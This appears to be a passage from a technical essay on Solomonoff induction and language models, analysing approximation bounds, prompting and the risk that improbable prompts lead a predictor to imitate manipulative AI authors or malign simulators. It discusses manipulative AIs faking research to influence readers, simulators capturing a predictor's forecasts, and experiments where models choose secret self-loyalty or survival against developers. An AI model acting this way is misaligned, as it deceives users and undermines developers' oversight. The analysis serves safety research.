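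The same accounting limits the error after any prompt. The training gap is a sum of non-negative terms, and the excess loss after a prompt $y$ enters it with weight $\xi(y)$. That excess, over the entire continuation, is therefore at most

$$\frac{\eta}{\xi(y)}$$

bits on average. With $\eta$ at 0.001, this keeps the excess below one bit only for prompts that start more than one training sequence in a thousand.

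Hardly any prompts of useful length are that common, even ordinary ones. But ordinary prompts are partly protected as a group. If business letters open 1 percent of the training sequences, the average excess after such openings is at most 0.1 bit, even though no particular letter is common. A prompt is risky when prompts like it are rare even taken together.

### From the average to the worst case

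An average over sources hides these failures almost completely. Li and Teng prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\big[S_n(\mu,\rho) - S_n(\mu,\xi)\big] \;\le\; \eta\ln 2$$

where $S_n$ is the error over the first $n$ symbols and the average gives each source its training weight. In the worked example the limit is about 0.0007. Averaging the single-source bound would not give this result: each source would contribute $w \times \eta/w = \eta$, and there are infinitely many sources. The proof instead splits the average error of $\rho$ exactly into the unavoidable error of $\xi$ and the squared difference between the two predictors' forecasts.

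Li and Teng suggest that this contrast explains why language models can score well on benchmarks that average over many tasks and still fail on rare ones. They cite similar findings about distillation, where a small model that learns to copy a larger one can improve on average but get worse on underrepresented groups.

A further theorem covers the cases in between. Suppose the test distribution makes no source more than $C$ times as likely as it was in training. The average error, beyond that of the ideal mixture for the test distribution, is then at most

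$$\ln 2\,\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

Setting $C$ to 1 recovers the average-case result, and setting it to $1/w$ covers a test on a single source. With a gap of 0.001 bit, the limit is about 12 for $C = 1{,}024$ and about 941 for $C = 2^{20}$.

Changing the reference machine is a shift of this kind. If the change alters program lengths by up to $c$ bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$. A ten-bit change can bring the approximation term back to 1,049, but for an exact predictor it would add only about 7 to Solomonoff's error bound.

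### Changing the training mix or the loss

Someone who knows which sources will matter can increase their share of the training data. If a family of sources makes up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the network's average error on that family exceeds that of the family's own ideal mixture by an amount of order $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, regardless of how rare the family was in the original data.

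| Training share $\lambda$ | $\log_2(1/\lambda)$ | $\eta/\lambda$ for a gap of 0.001 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 10 |
| About one in a million ($2^{-20}$) | 20 | 1,049 |

The figures assume that the network reaches the same gap on the new mixture, which is not guaranteed. They also describe the family's average, not each member. If random programs make up 1 percent of the data, their terms as a group are 6.6 and 0.1. But a single program with weight $2^{-20}$ among them has an overall weight of $2^{-20}/100$, so its approximation term is about 105,000. Mixing in real text has the same limitation, because it helps with prompts that resemble the text but leaves strange ones rare.

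Li and Teng also consider training on the square of a sequence's log loss. The term $\eta/w$ then becomes $\sqrt{\eta/w}$, where $\eta$ is now the gap in the new loss, and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The minimiser of this loss gives the least probable sequences more probability than the original mixture does, so even a perfectly trained network would not match the universal prior.

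These bounds take the gap as given, but a finite training set may not keep it small. Li and Teng give an example in which a learner must choose between "always zero" and a coin that lands on one a quarter of the time. If every flip in training is zero, the learner picks "always zero", and its log loss on a fair coin is infinite. They show that for squared error the effect of limited data shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest training sequence. For sequences of 100 fair coin flips, the proof guarantees nothing useful without well over $2^{200}$ training sequences.

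### What this implies for conditioning

Li and Teng's construction suggests an inference about manipulative agents, although they do not discuss such agents. A user who types the abstract of a proof that nobody has found yet chooses a prefix that the training distribution almost never produces. Suppose all prompts of this kind together start one training sequence in $2^{100}$. A predictor could then replace its forecasts for the next 1,000 bits with coin flips, and its average training loss would rise by less than $10^{-27}$ bits, so training would do practically nothing to correct it.

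The network's output after an improbable prompt depends on its inductive bias, which is how its architecture and training procedure lead it to generalise from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones. This bias could resemble the universal prior by favouring simple programs, but low training loss would not establish that it does.

The universal predictor might continue a prompt correctly where the network produces nonsense. It might also give most of its probability to a manipulative hypothesis, which is a program whose output an agent chooses to influence the reader. The network may never have learned what that program prints, and would then continue in the style of ordinary text. The network could also write something manipulative where the universal prior does not favour a manipulative hypothesis. Applying either the universal predictor's accuracy guarantee or a prediction of manipulation to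 the network therefore requires evidence about the network itself.

### Evidence from networks outside their training distribution

The altered predictor in the lower bound is artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce it. Experiments with small networks suggest that the exact mixture can remain a good guide to a trained network's predictions, even on data the mixture would almost never generate.

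The closest match is an experiment in *Learning Source Structure* (2026). Feder and Urbanke trained small transformers on sequences of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of numbers between 1 and 8. The two numbers followed separate Markov chains, in which the next value depends only on the current one. For the test, they shuffled the symbols so that the pairs no longer behaved like two independent chains. The exact Bayesian predictor can't adapt fully to this, because no source in its mixture has the shuffled structure.

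Feder and Urbanke calculated in advance that the Bayesian predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol more than a predictor given the true source. After 1,024 symbols, the measured gap was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. The transformer matched the Bayesian predictor less closely early in the sequence. After 32 symbols, a two-layer transformer was 0.209 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, and four-layer ones were about 0.062 bits worse.

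Network capacity also mattered. In another experiment, the assignment of symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, and the network had to infer it. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers, with more training, came within about 0.002 bits per symbol of the exact predictor. Over 1,024 positions, that difference would still add up to about 2 bits per sequence, some 2,000 times the gap in the worked example.

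Feder and Urbanke used only synthetic sources and models with at most 26 million parameters, and they caution that similar losses do not prove that a network computes a posterior. Still, their results give reason to doubt that a network's behaviour becomes arbitrary as soon as a prompt is improbable. They attribute the match to the attention layers collecting statistics from the prompt and the other layers turning these into a forecast. If an improbable prompt produces statistics in a familiar range, the same process might still work.

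A network can also predict better than the mixture by departing from it. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer a linear function from 50 examples in the prompt. Each function had ten coefficients, and the training functions came from a limited range of directions in that ten-dimensional space. A Bayesian predictor whose prior is this training distribution cannot infer a function outside the range, so at best it can choose the nearest one inside.

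Transformers trained on a narrow range of directions also failed outside it. But once the range extended to about 120 degrees from its centre, or about 135 degrees with noisy examples, the networks handled every direction about equally well, including those excluded from training. They could do this only because they had not fully learned the Bayesian solution. Ordinary least squares, a simple method, works for all directions, and the networks trained on a wide range performed much like it. No comparably simple rule was available in Feder and Urbanke's shuffled test, which may be why those networks made the same errors as the mixture.

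What a network trains on, and for how long, can also matter. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes transformers that move between matching a Bayesian mixture over the particular tasks in the training set and matching a mixture over the wider distribution those tasks came from. In some conditions, the networks generalised more widely for a time and then lost that ability as training continued. Two networks with the same architecture could therefore respond differently to an unfamiliar prompt because one had trained for longer.

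Networks depart further from the Bayesian account when given inputs that no text can express. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks on flips of randomly biased coins, then compared two ways of steering them towards a coin with a bias of 0.2: ordinary prompts and soft prefixes, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm adjusts and feeds to the network in place of symbols. A soft prefix of length six worked better than the best possible sequence of six coin flips. Soft prefixes even made untrained transformers predict well. However, no prefix could make a trained network predict optimally for a mixture of two different coins.

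More encouragingly, the same paper proves that with a suitable prompt, the ideal predictor $M$ can approximate any computable distribution over a continuation of fixed length. The prompt in the proof consists of longer and longer samples from the desired distribution, and it may have to be extremely long. It is an open problem whether short prompts can achieve the same. A long prompt is also a poor solution for a network that becomes unreliable beyond its training length, as the BrainPhoque transformers did after 256 symbols.

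Short prompts that work well are often improbable, even for simple tasks. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (2025), Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues consider a predictor for two equally likely coins, the first producing ones 20 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. The best prompt for making it predict the second coin is all ones, rather than a sequence with 70 percent ones. Five ones favour the second coin by about 525 to 1, whereas ten flips with seven ones favour it by only about 339 to 1. Typical samples from the desired source can therefore be weaker prompts than sequences the source would seldom produce. People who search for the most effective prompt may end up using prefixes for which low training loss is little evidence of how the network behaves.

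Wenliang and colleagues also found that the best prompt was hard to identify reliably, even when they tried every sequence up to a maximum length on networks with near-optimal training. The exact Bayesian predictor had the same problem in several of their tests, because many prompts worked almost equally well and random variation in the test data determined which one scored highest.

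## Why an improbable prompt can lead a predictor to imitate an AI

A network that matched its training mixture exactly would avoid the errors in Li and Teng's construction, but its answers could still be dangerous. A user who types the abstract of a proof nobody has found hopes the predictor will continue it as a human mathematician would, but the predictor continues it as the abstract's most likely author would. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when a prompt describes work beyond what people usually produce, this author may be an AI system, perhaps one that would try to manipulate the reader.

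### From a text to its author

A text's continuation depends on who is writing it, so a good predictor has to infer the author. Hubinger and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. After the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution, which is probably how most papers with that title would begin. When they added "ARC Technical Report", which names a research organisation, the model generated text promising a full solution. The new title implied a different kind of author, though not necessarily a competent one.

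Sometimes the inferred author is an AI. Another version of GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." When the researchers instead asked for the author right after the title, the model gave the name "Sophia". The article's style may have shifted the inference, but OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

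The quality of a text is evidence about its author. Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, it was almost certainly a computer. Suppose that engines play 1 percent of recorded games, and that half of their games are exceptional, compared with one in a million games between people. An exceptional game is then about 5,000 times more likely to have come from an engine than from people.

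Hubinger and colleagues expect the same to happen with writing and research. As more AI text appears online, the prior probability that an AI wrote a given text rises. As AI systems improve, high-quality work also becomes stronger evidence that an AI wrote it.

An AI author need not be dangerous, and nobody worries about the motives behind an engine's chess moves. The argument therefore needs the further premise that some possible AI authors are manipulative. Such an AI could publish a convincing solution to a research problem, written so that people who obtain it from a predictor will do something the AI wants. Not every AI with bad goals would bother, but the cost could be small. james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, imagine an AI that has already taken over its world and spends a thousand years faking human research, in the hope of gaining influence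 in worlds where it does not exist. (The second author is Hubinger.)

An improbable prompt can lead a predictor to imitate a manipulative AI even if no such AI appears in the training data. People can describe machines that nobody has built, and a predictor that learns from their writing can assign some probability to such a machine existing. If a prompt is much more probable when the machine exists than when it doesn't, then by Bayes' rule, conditioning on the prompt raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect predictors to imitate manipulative superintelligent AIs before any exist.

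To imitate a malicious superintelligence, the predictor only needs to represent the possibility of one and make a reasonable guess at what it would write. The predictor does not have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to act as a malicious superintelligence would. Taking that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher has only human abilities. The comparison shows that the output would be untrustworthy, but it is less informative about how much harm the output would do, since a weak predictor can only write weak manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues think that hundreds of people acting this way could pose an existential risk.

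The risk also depends on the date the predictor infers for a prompt. If it takes a paper to be from 2050, someone has had more time to build a manipulative AI. james.lucassen and evhub treat this as a separate source of risk, which grows with the amount of history the predictor has to fill in. If such an AI had a 1 percent chance of appearing each year, the chance would be about 10 percent after ten years and over 99.99 percent after a thousand. Asking about the present avoids this added risk but makes an advanced result more surprising, which is itself evidence for a hidden AI.

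Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting the future is fairly safe if manipulative AIs are unlikely to exist, but dangerous if they are likely to. Without a way around this problem, conditioning a predictor would help only in worlds that would have been safe anyway.

### The safe floor

The argument implies a limit on how improbable a prompt can safely be. Let $m$ be the predictor's prior probability that there is already a manipulative AI able to fake any observation. Let $q$ be the probability that the intended process, such as ordinary human research, would produce the prompt $x$. If the AI would certainly arrange for the prompt to appear, Bayes' rule gives

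$$P(\text{AI} \mid x) = \frac{m}{m + (1-m)\,q}$$

With $m$ at 0.001, the results are:

| Probability of the prompt under the intended process | Posterior probability of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% |

The two explanations are equally probable when $q = m/(1-m)$, which is approximately $m$ when $m$ is small. This value is the safe floor, below which a manipulating agent is a more probable explanation of the prompt than the intended process. Even a 9 percent risk is hardly safe, so the floor should not serve as a target.

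Both $m$ and $q$ are the predictor's probabilities, which can differ from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns nuclear war an extremely low probability because of its understanding of international politics. A user who puts the chance of war at 1 percent would calculate a 9 percent risk from a prompt that describes one, but if the predictor's figure is one in a million, the risk is 99.9 percent. Hubinger and colleagues also note that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories have built could make $m$ quite high by the time anyone has such a powerful predictor.

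How improbable a condition a user should choose depends on how likely other plans are to succeed. james.lucassen and evhub advise against any condition whose probability is below the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan would succeed. With $m$ at 0.001, this limit is about 0.001 if the alternative has an even chance of success, 0.0001 if it has a 10 percent chance, and 0.009 if it has a 90 percent chance. They add that going anywhere near the limit would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

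Comparing only genuine research with a manipulative AI leaves out more ordinary explanations. A paper that claims to solve a famous problem might be a hoax or a work of fiction, or the predictor might treat the text as somebody's prompt to a language model. Suppose the prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from genuine research, the same chance of coming from a manipulative AI, and a one-in-10,000 chance of coming from a hoax. The hoax explanation then has 98 percent of the posterior probability.

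This protects the user from manipulation but also makes the answer useless. The natural response is to add evidence that the text is serious, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest reports on several different days and cryptographically signed endorsements. Such evidence rules out the incompetent forgers first. If only one hoaxer in 100,000 could fake all of it, the hoax explanation practically disappears, leaving research and the AI with a probability of about 50 percent each.

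### Would the AI produce exactly this prompt?

The formula assumes that the AI makes the chosen condition come true with probability one. The AI must therefore know what the user will ask for, and want and be able to supply it. Even an AI that can fake any single observation cannot fake incompatible ones in the same world. If users might ask about either a war in 2030 or a peaceful 2030, the AI can fake only one of them.

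Let $p$ be the probability that the AI produces this particular condition. The posterior odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid x)}{P(\text{intended} \mid x)} = \frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{p}{q}$$

and the floor falls from about $m$ to about $pm$. Hubinger and colleagues accept this correction in a footnote. With $m$ and $p$ both at 0.001, a one-in-a-million condition gives the AI about half of the posterior instead of 99.9 percent.

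Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, raised this objection in a comment on james.lucassen and evhub's post. He suggested that users could lower $p$ by listing ten suitable conditions and choosing one at random. An AI that knew the list could match the choice at most a tenth of the time.

Lucassen replied that the gain from choosing at random is mostly an illusion. Suppose four conditions are equally useful and mutually exclusive, and each has a natural probability of 1/8. Conditioning on one that the AI can foresee multiplies the odds of manipulation by eight. If the user picks one at random, the AI matches it a quarter of the time, so the factor falls to two. But the user would get the same factor by conditioning on the statement that one of the four happens, which has a natural probability of 1/2. Choosing at random is therefore equivalent to asking for something less specific. Jermyn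 agreed and concluded that a user should choose the least specific condition that works. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomisation.

The example assumes that the AI knows the list. If it doesn't, $p$ could be much lower. This assumption seems to me the weakest part of the original argument.

 Nobody knows how well an AI in one world could guess the wording of prompts that people will write in another.

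### The same calculation for a universal prior

Hubinger and colleagues mention Solomonoff induction only briefly, as an example of a predictor that treats its camera as unknown. They do not calculate a floor for it, but the derivation also works if program weights replace the probabilities.

Let $W_A$ be the total weight of all programs in which an agent chooses the output. These programs do not all print the same thing. If a fraction $2^{-s}$ of their weight belongs to programs that print the prompt $x$, then singling out this prompt costs the agents $s$ bits. The programs for the intended process have a total weight of their own, $W_H$, and give the prompt a probability of $2^{-b}$. The manipulative hypotheses have the larger share of the posterior when

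$$W_H\,2^{-b} \;<\; W_A\,2^{-s}$$

The right side is the new lower bound. It equals $W_A$ if the agents always print the right prompt, and it halves for each bit they need to single out that prompt.

Suppose the intended process has weight $W_H = 2^{-500}$ and the manipulative agents have weight $W_A = 2^{-530}$, so the agents start with a disadvantage of 30 bits. A prompt with probability $2^{-100}$ under the intended process brings the total for the intended process to 600 bits. If the agents can single out the prompt with 60 bits, their total is 590 bits, and manipulation is about 1,000 times as probable as the intended process. If they need 80 bits, their total is 610 bits, and the intended process is about 1,000 times as probable as manipulation.

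The danger comes from prompts that describe improbable events but are easy to predict as requests. A proof of a famous conjecture may be very unlikely to appear this year, yet it is an obvious thing to ask a predictor for. An agent that understands its users could pick out such a prompt using few bits. Arbitrary details don't give the agent this advantage. If a user adds the results of 30 coin flips, the ordinary explanation of the prompt and the explanation involving an agent both need 30 more bits, so the odds between them stay the same, much as in Lucassen's reply about random choice.

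Several features of the universal prior move the floor compared with the ordinary calculation:

| Feature | Effect on the floor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in every computable world count | Raises it | $W_A$ includes agents outside our world |
| Each agent's world needs a program | Lowers it | Every extra bit halves the weight |
| The agent must single out the prompt | Lowers it | The cost of $s$ bits multiplies the floor by $2^{-s}$ |
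| Running time is free | Raises it | An agent can compute for as long as it likes to predict the user |
| A long record of real data precedes the prompt | Usually lowers it | Real data favour the true source on average |

The net effect is unknown, because nobody can compute $W_A$ or $s$, and both depend on the reference machine. If changing the machine makes the agents' programs 10 bits shorter and the intended programs 10 bits longer, the agents' weight relative to the intended programs grows by a factor of about a million.

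For agents within our world, the universal calculation is close to the ordinary one because both explanations include the same description of the world. A prior of 0.001 for a manipulative AI then corresponds to a difference of about 10 bits in description length. The universal prior also gives weight to agents outside our world, including simulators who target the predictor whatever the prompt.

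It also adds a competing program that stores the prompt, prints it and continues with zeros. In the example, a program of this kind shorter than 590 bits would outweigh both the agents and the intended process. A prompt below the floor can therefore produce nonsense instead of manipulation.

### AI-written text and text about AIs

In practice, the strength of the argument depends partly on what share of the texts as good as the one in the prompt comes from AI systems. As the chess example shows, this is the relevant measure, rather than AI systems' share of all text.

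Some training sets now include AI-written text by design. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to write 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write short comments for 51.4 million documents. These figures don't measure how often AI systems write expert-level proofs or code, so they are more relevant to the prior probability that an AI wrote a text than to what can be inferred from the text's quality.

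Tice and colleagues provide more direct evidence of what happens once a model takes the author to be an AI. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same kind of web text, but varied what it said about AI. One model trained on unfiltered text, and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on unfiltered text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

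The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two options. The misaligned option served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based ones.

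| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

These results support the claim that a model can learn how to imitate a misaligned AI from descriptions alone. But the added text about misaligned AIs had only a small effect, which did not extend to the textbook questions. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on this text made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. The benefit of adding text about aligned AIs lasted better. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on that text chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

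Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions are a simple test and that their models are far behind the frontier. They also could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds. The experiment is also limited as evidence for the argument about improbable prompts, because the test prompt states that the author is an AI. It therefore does not show whether a model would infer this from the quality of a text.

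Minder and colleagues added first-person comments to the training data instead of stories about AIs. In each comment, an assistant character reflects on a document in light of a written set of values. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters. Models trained on the comments from the beginning made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models trained on them only near the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and about 19 at the larger.

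Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from adding their documents late. The two studies used different texts and tests, so they do not show when such text has to appear. Both found that text about an AI character can change how a model later plays one.

The effect might grow as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a 2025 remark by Hubinger that the problem could get far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AIs, because existing text describes those more negatively. This is a conjecture, but it fits the original argument, because a prompt for superhuman work makes it more likely that the author is a superhuman AI, the kind of author described most negatively.

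### Does the argument apply to fine-tuned assistants?

Most people use language models that developers have fine-tuned as assistants, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Critics can object that such a model produces answers that earn reward rather than predicting what would follow a prompt, so the most likely author of the prompt may be irrelevant.

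The opposing view, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, but one conditioned on a description such as "the following text is helpful". They consider this plausible but uncertain.

The best theoretical support comes from a result by Korbak and co-workers about RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r(y)$ the reward for a text $y$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome is

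$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The floor argument still applies, because rewarding exceptional work also conditions the model. If texts by a manipulative AI receive $7\beta$ more reward than texts by people, their relative odds increase by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100, which raises a prior of 0.001 to about 52 percent.

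Real training may not reach this ideal. A model that predicts people already contains mechanisms for planning, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could repurpose them to pursue reward directly. An agent with a simple goal might also be easier for the network to represent than a complicated description of the right kind of helpful assistant. In either case, changing the condition would not ensure safety. Hubinger and colleagues reply that this would be a problem for every method based on RLHF, since developers would have no reason to expect anything other than a deceptive model. This is a fair point when comparing methods, but it does not show that the predictive account is true.

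A newer defence is the persona selection model of Marks and co-workers, which Minder and colleagues adopt. It holds that a language model learns many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning assembles the assistant from them. The lasting effects of early training text fit this account, as does Minder and colleagues' finding that the benefits of that text shrank when the fine-tuning data did not match the character in the earlier comments.

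Models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples provide mixed evidence. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also describe themselves as misaligned AIs, which fits their having taken on a consistent character, but that other models give harmful answers while identifying as aligned. A single inferred author does not easily explain both patterns.

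Even if the conditioning hypothesis is right, developers cannot tell from good answers which condition they have imposed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can earn the same reward. An assistant that has learned to call itself an AI is also already imitating an AI before the user types anything, and only the kind of AI remains uncertain.

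## Manipulative agents inside the universal prior

A manipulative AI that fakes a proof belongs to the same world as its reader, but the universal prior also gives weight to programs that simulate different worlds, with their own physics and inhabitants. If a civilisation in one of these worlds controls its program's output, it could reproduce our data exactly and then continue the sequence however it likes. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such programs may hold most of the weight whenever somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision.

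In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu restated the argument and collected objections to it. LessWrong's index of forum posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, has entries from 2018 to 2025. Nearly all of this debate is informal, and most of the numbers in it are guesses.

### Christiano's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Some short programs simulate whole worlds, and civilisations arise in some of those worlds.
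2. Some members of these civilisations want to influence people elsewhere who rely on the universal prior.
3. They can make their program print a user's data correctly and then deviate when it suits them.
4. A program of this kind may be shorter than the intended one, which has to describe our world and also where in it the data come from.

If all four are true, manipulative hypotheses outweigh the intended program even after the predictor has seen all the user's data.

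For the first premise, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written it in 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at long intervals, for a total of about 16. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so the program can run for as long as evolution takes. The starting pattern is the weak point of this estimate. Xu bases its size on patterns of 10 or 12 cells that grow forever or copy themselves, which are far simpler than intelligent life, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the whole program.

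The fourth premise is the surprising one, because a detour through another world sounds like extra work. Xu compares it to python^10, an invented programming language in which every letter of code has to appear ten times in a row, except inside quoted text. Python has a command, `exec`, that runs code stored as quoted text. The shortest way to write almost any long program in python^10 is therefore to write `exec` in 40 characters and put normal Python inside the quotes. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, these programs would bypass them. A program could take a similar detour through a simulated civilisation.

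The program containing the agents can be shorter than the intended program because the intended program has to specify where the data come from. Suppose they come from a camera. A program that simulates our universe from the beginning still has to locate the camera in it. If the universe contains $10^{22}$ planets, singling out one of them takes about 73 bits, and the program must also specify the camera's position, the time at which the recording starts and the format in which a hard drive stores it. The agents' program needs none of this information, because the agents can simulate other worlds, look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, and copy the data those people have. It only has to specify a world that produces such agents and a place to read their output.

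### How a few bits decide the outcome

Let $\ell_I$ be the length of the intended program and $\ell_A$ the length of the program with the agents. Both print the data $x$, so the posterior odds depend only on the difference in length:

$$\frac{P(\text{agents} \mid x)}{P(\text{intended} \mid x)} = 2^{\,\ell_I - \ell_A}$$

A saving of 10 bits gives the agents odds of 1,024 to 1 in their favor, and a saving of 20 bits gives them about a million to one. The following figures are invented to show what goes into each total.

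| Part of the description | Intended program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of the world | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 150 bits | 40 bits |
| The civilisation decides to interfere | – | 20 bits |
| It chooses this user's data | – | 80 bits |
| Total | 350 bits | 340 bits |

The last two terms in the total for the agents' program are probabilities expressed in bits. If one civilisation in a million tries to interfere, only a millionth of the weight of such programs counts, which is equivalent to making the program 20 bits longer. In this example, the agents' program has a 10-bit advantage over the intended one, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. If choosing the user took 100 bits instead of 80, the intended program would have the same advantage. Nobody can estimate any of these quantities to within 20 bits, so arithmetic alone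 cannot determine which program gets more weight.

Christiano and Xu give reasons to expect the agents to lose few bits. A civilisation that acts only one time in a thousand loses 10 bits. If the agents have a lead of 1,000 to 1, halving their chance of acting lowers their share of the posterior only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. Xu adds that the agents can ignore most users, because they care only about people whose reference machine makes the agents' own world short to describe. Xu guesses that this is true of one universe in a million to one in a billion, so ignoring the rest saves 20 to 30 bits. Concentrating on the one decision in a thousand that matters most saves another 10.

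Another comparison in Xu's essay is less convincing, because a text can be much longer than the shortest program that prints it. Xu estimates that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, and concludes that any program that fits the data must be about that long, which leaves plenty of room for a civilisation of 1,000 bytes. But a short program can print a million digits of pi, and if our universe has simple laws and a simple beginning, the intended program could also be far shorter than a megabyte. Xu acknowledges some circularity in the estimate.

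### Why the error bound does not rule this out

If the intended program is 350 bits long, Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that a predictor that always bets on the more likely bit makes at most 350 errors, however long it runs. This limit does not necessarily rule out manipulation.

But the theorem limits the number of errors, not when they occur. Agents who print a million correct bits and then one false bit stay well within that limit. In the example, they start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in their favor, and every error they cause at least halves the remaining weight, so they can cause at most ten before the intended program determines the predictions. Ten errors in a million forecasts is an excellent record, but a single error could be disastrous if somebody uses the forecast to choose which software to run next. A user who conditions the predictor on a prompt and acts on the continuation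 may not see any later data that would expose the error.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it has to specify when to deviate. Xu replies that the program describes a world whose inhabitants work out for themselves that they should be accurate until an important decision comes up, so it contains no instruction about when to deviate.

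The simulators can't deviate very often, though. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, points out that simulators would want to intervene at moments with short descriptions, and few moments have them. Only about two million positions in a sequence have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, which is one position in half a million in a record of $10^{12}$ bits. The predictor should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, but Wyeth thinks the possibility could influence it for many years, particularly around important moments.

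With unlimited data, the agents would have no lasting influence in a computable world that the predictor's output does not affect, since no computable method can keep outpredicting $M$ there. But nobody knows how much data it takes to remove their influence. The guarantee also fails if the predictor's output does affect the world. Agents have a reason to interfere only when people act on the forecasts, which is one of the cases the guarantee does not cover.

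### Two ways to model a camera

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a closely related problem they call anthropic capture. It occurs when a predictor assigns high probability to its data coming from a simulation, because the people or AI systems running the simulation can then shape its forecasts by deciding what happens next. Whether this can occur depends on how the predictor models its camera, the process that turns the world into its data.

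A predictor might model the camera as one specific physical process. For a language model, this process would be the collection of web pages by actual companies. Such a predictor may be unsure about the details of the process, but it always predicts what that process will record next. If a simulation elsewhere contains a perfect copy of the camera, what happens to the copy is irrelevant because it is a different camera.

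A predictor can also treat the camera as unknown and consider any process that fits the data. It then has no basis for excluding a simulated camera that has recorded the same data. Hubinger and colleagues give Solomonoff induction as an example. Its hypotheses are programs that print strings, and the definition of $M$ does not tie the string to a particular device in our world.

They describe two ways the predictor could be captured. It might give simulations a high prior probability whatever the prompt, for example because it predicts that a future AI will run a great many of them to influence the predictor. Or an improbable prompt might raise the probability it gives to being in a simulation. If a user conditions on a lucky result from a random number generator, the predictor may favor the hypothesis that somebody arranged the result, which is easy to do in a simulation.

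Conditioning works poorly against both, because a simulation could contain anything a user can put in a prompt, and simulators who are copying the user's data will reproduce the prompt too. The user can stick to probable prompts, but this makes conditioning much less useful. The probability of a simulation therefore sets a second safe floor on the probability of a prompt. Asking about the past can lower the floor that comes from AI systems in our own world, since fewer of them existed then, but it doesn't make a simulation any less likely. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning and basic training techniques will probably not solve the problem, and that developers would need to look inside the model to check how it represents its camera.

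A model trained only on human text might never learn to consider simulations, because doing so would not improve its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues mention this hope but warn that a model with a very general method of searching for explanations would consider them anyway. Training on random-program data makes such a method more likely, because the network cannot do well by assuming one particular camera.

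### Prefixes that are easy to single out

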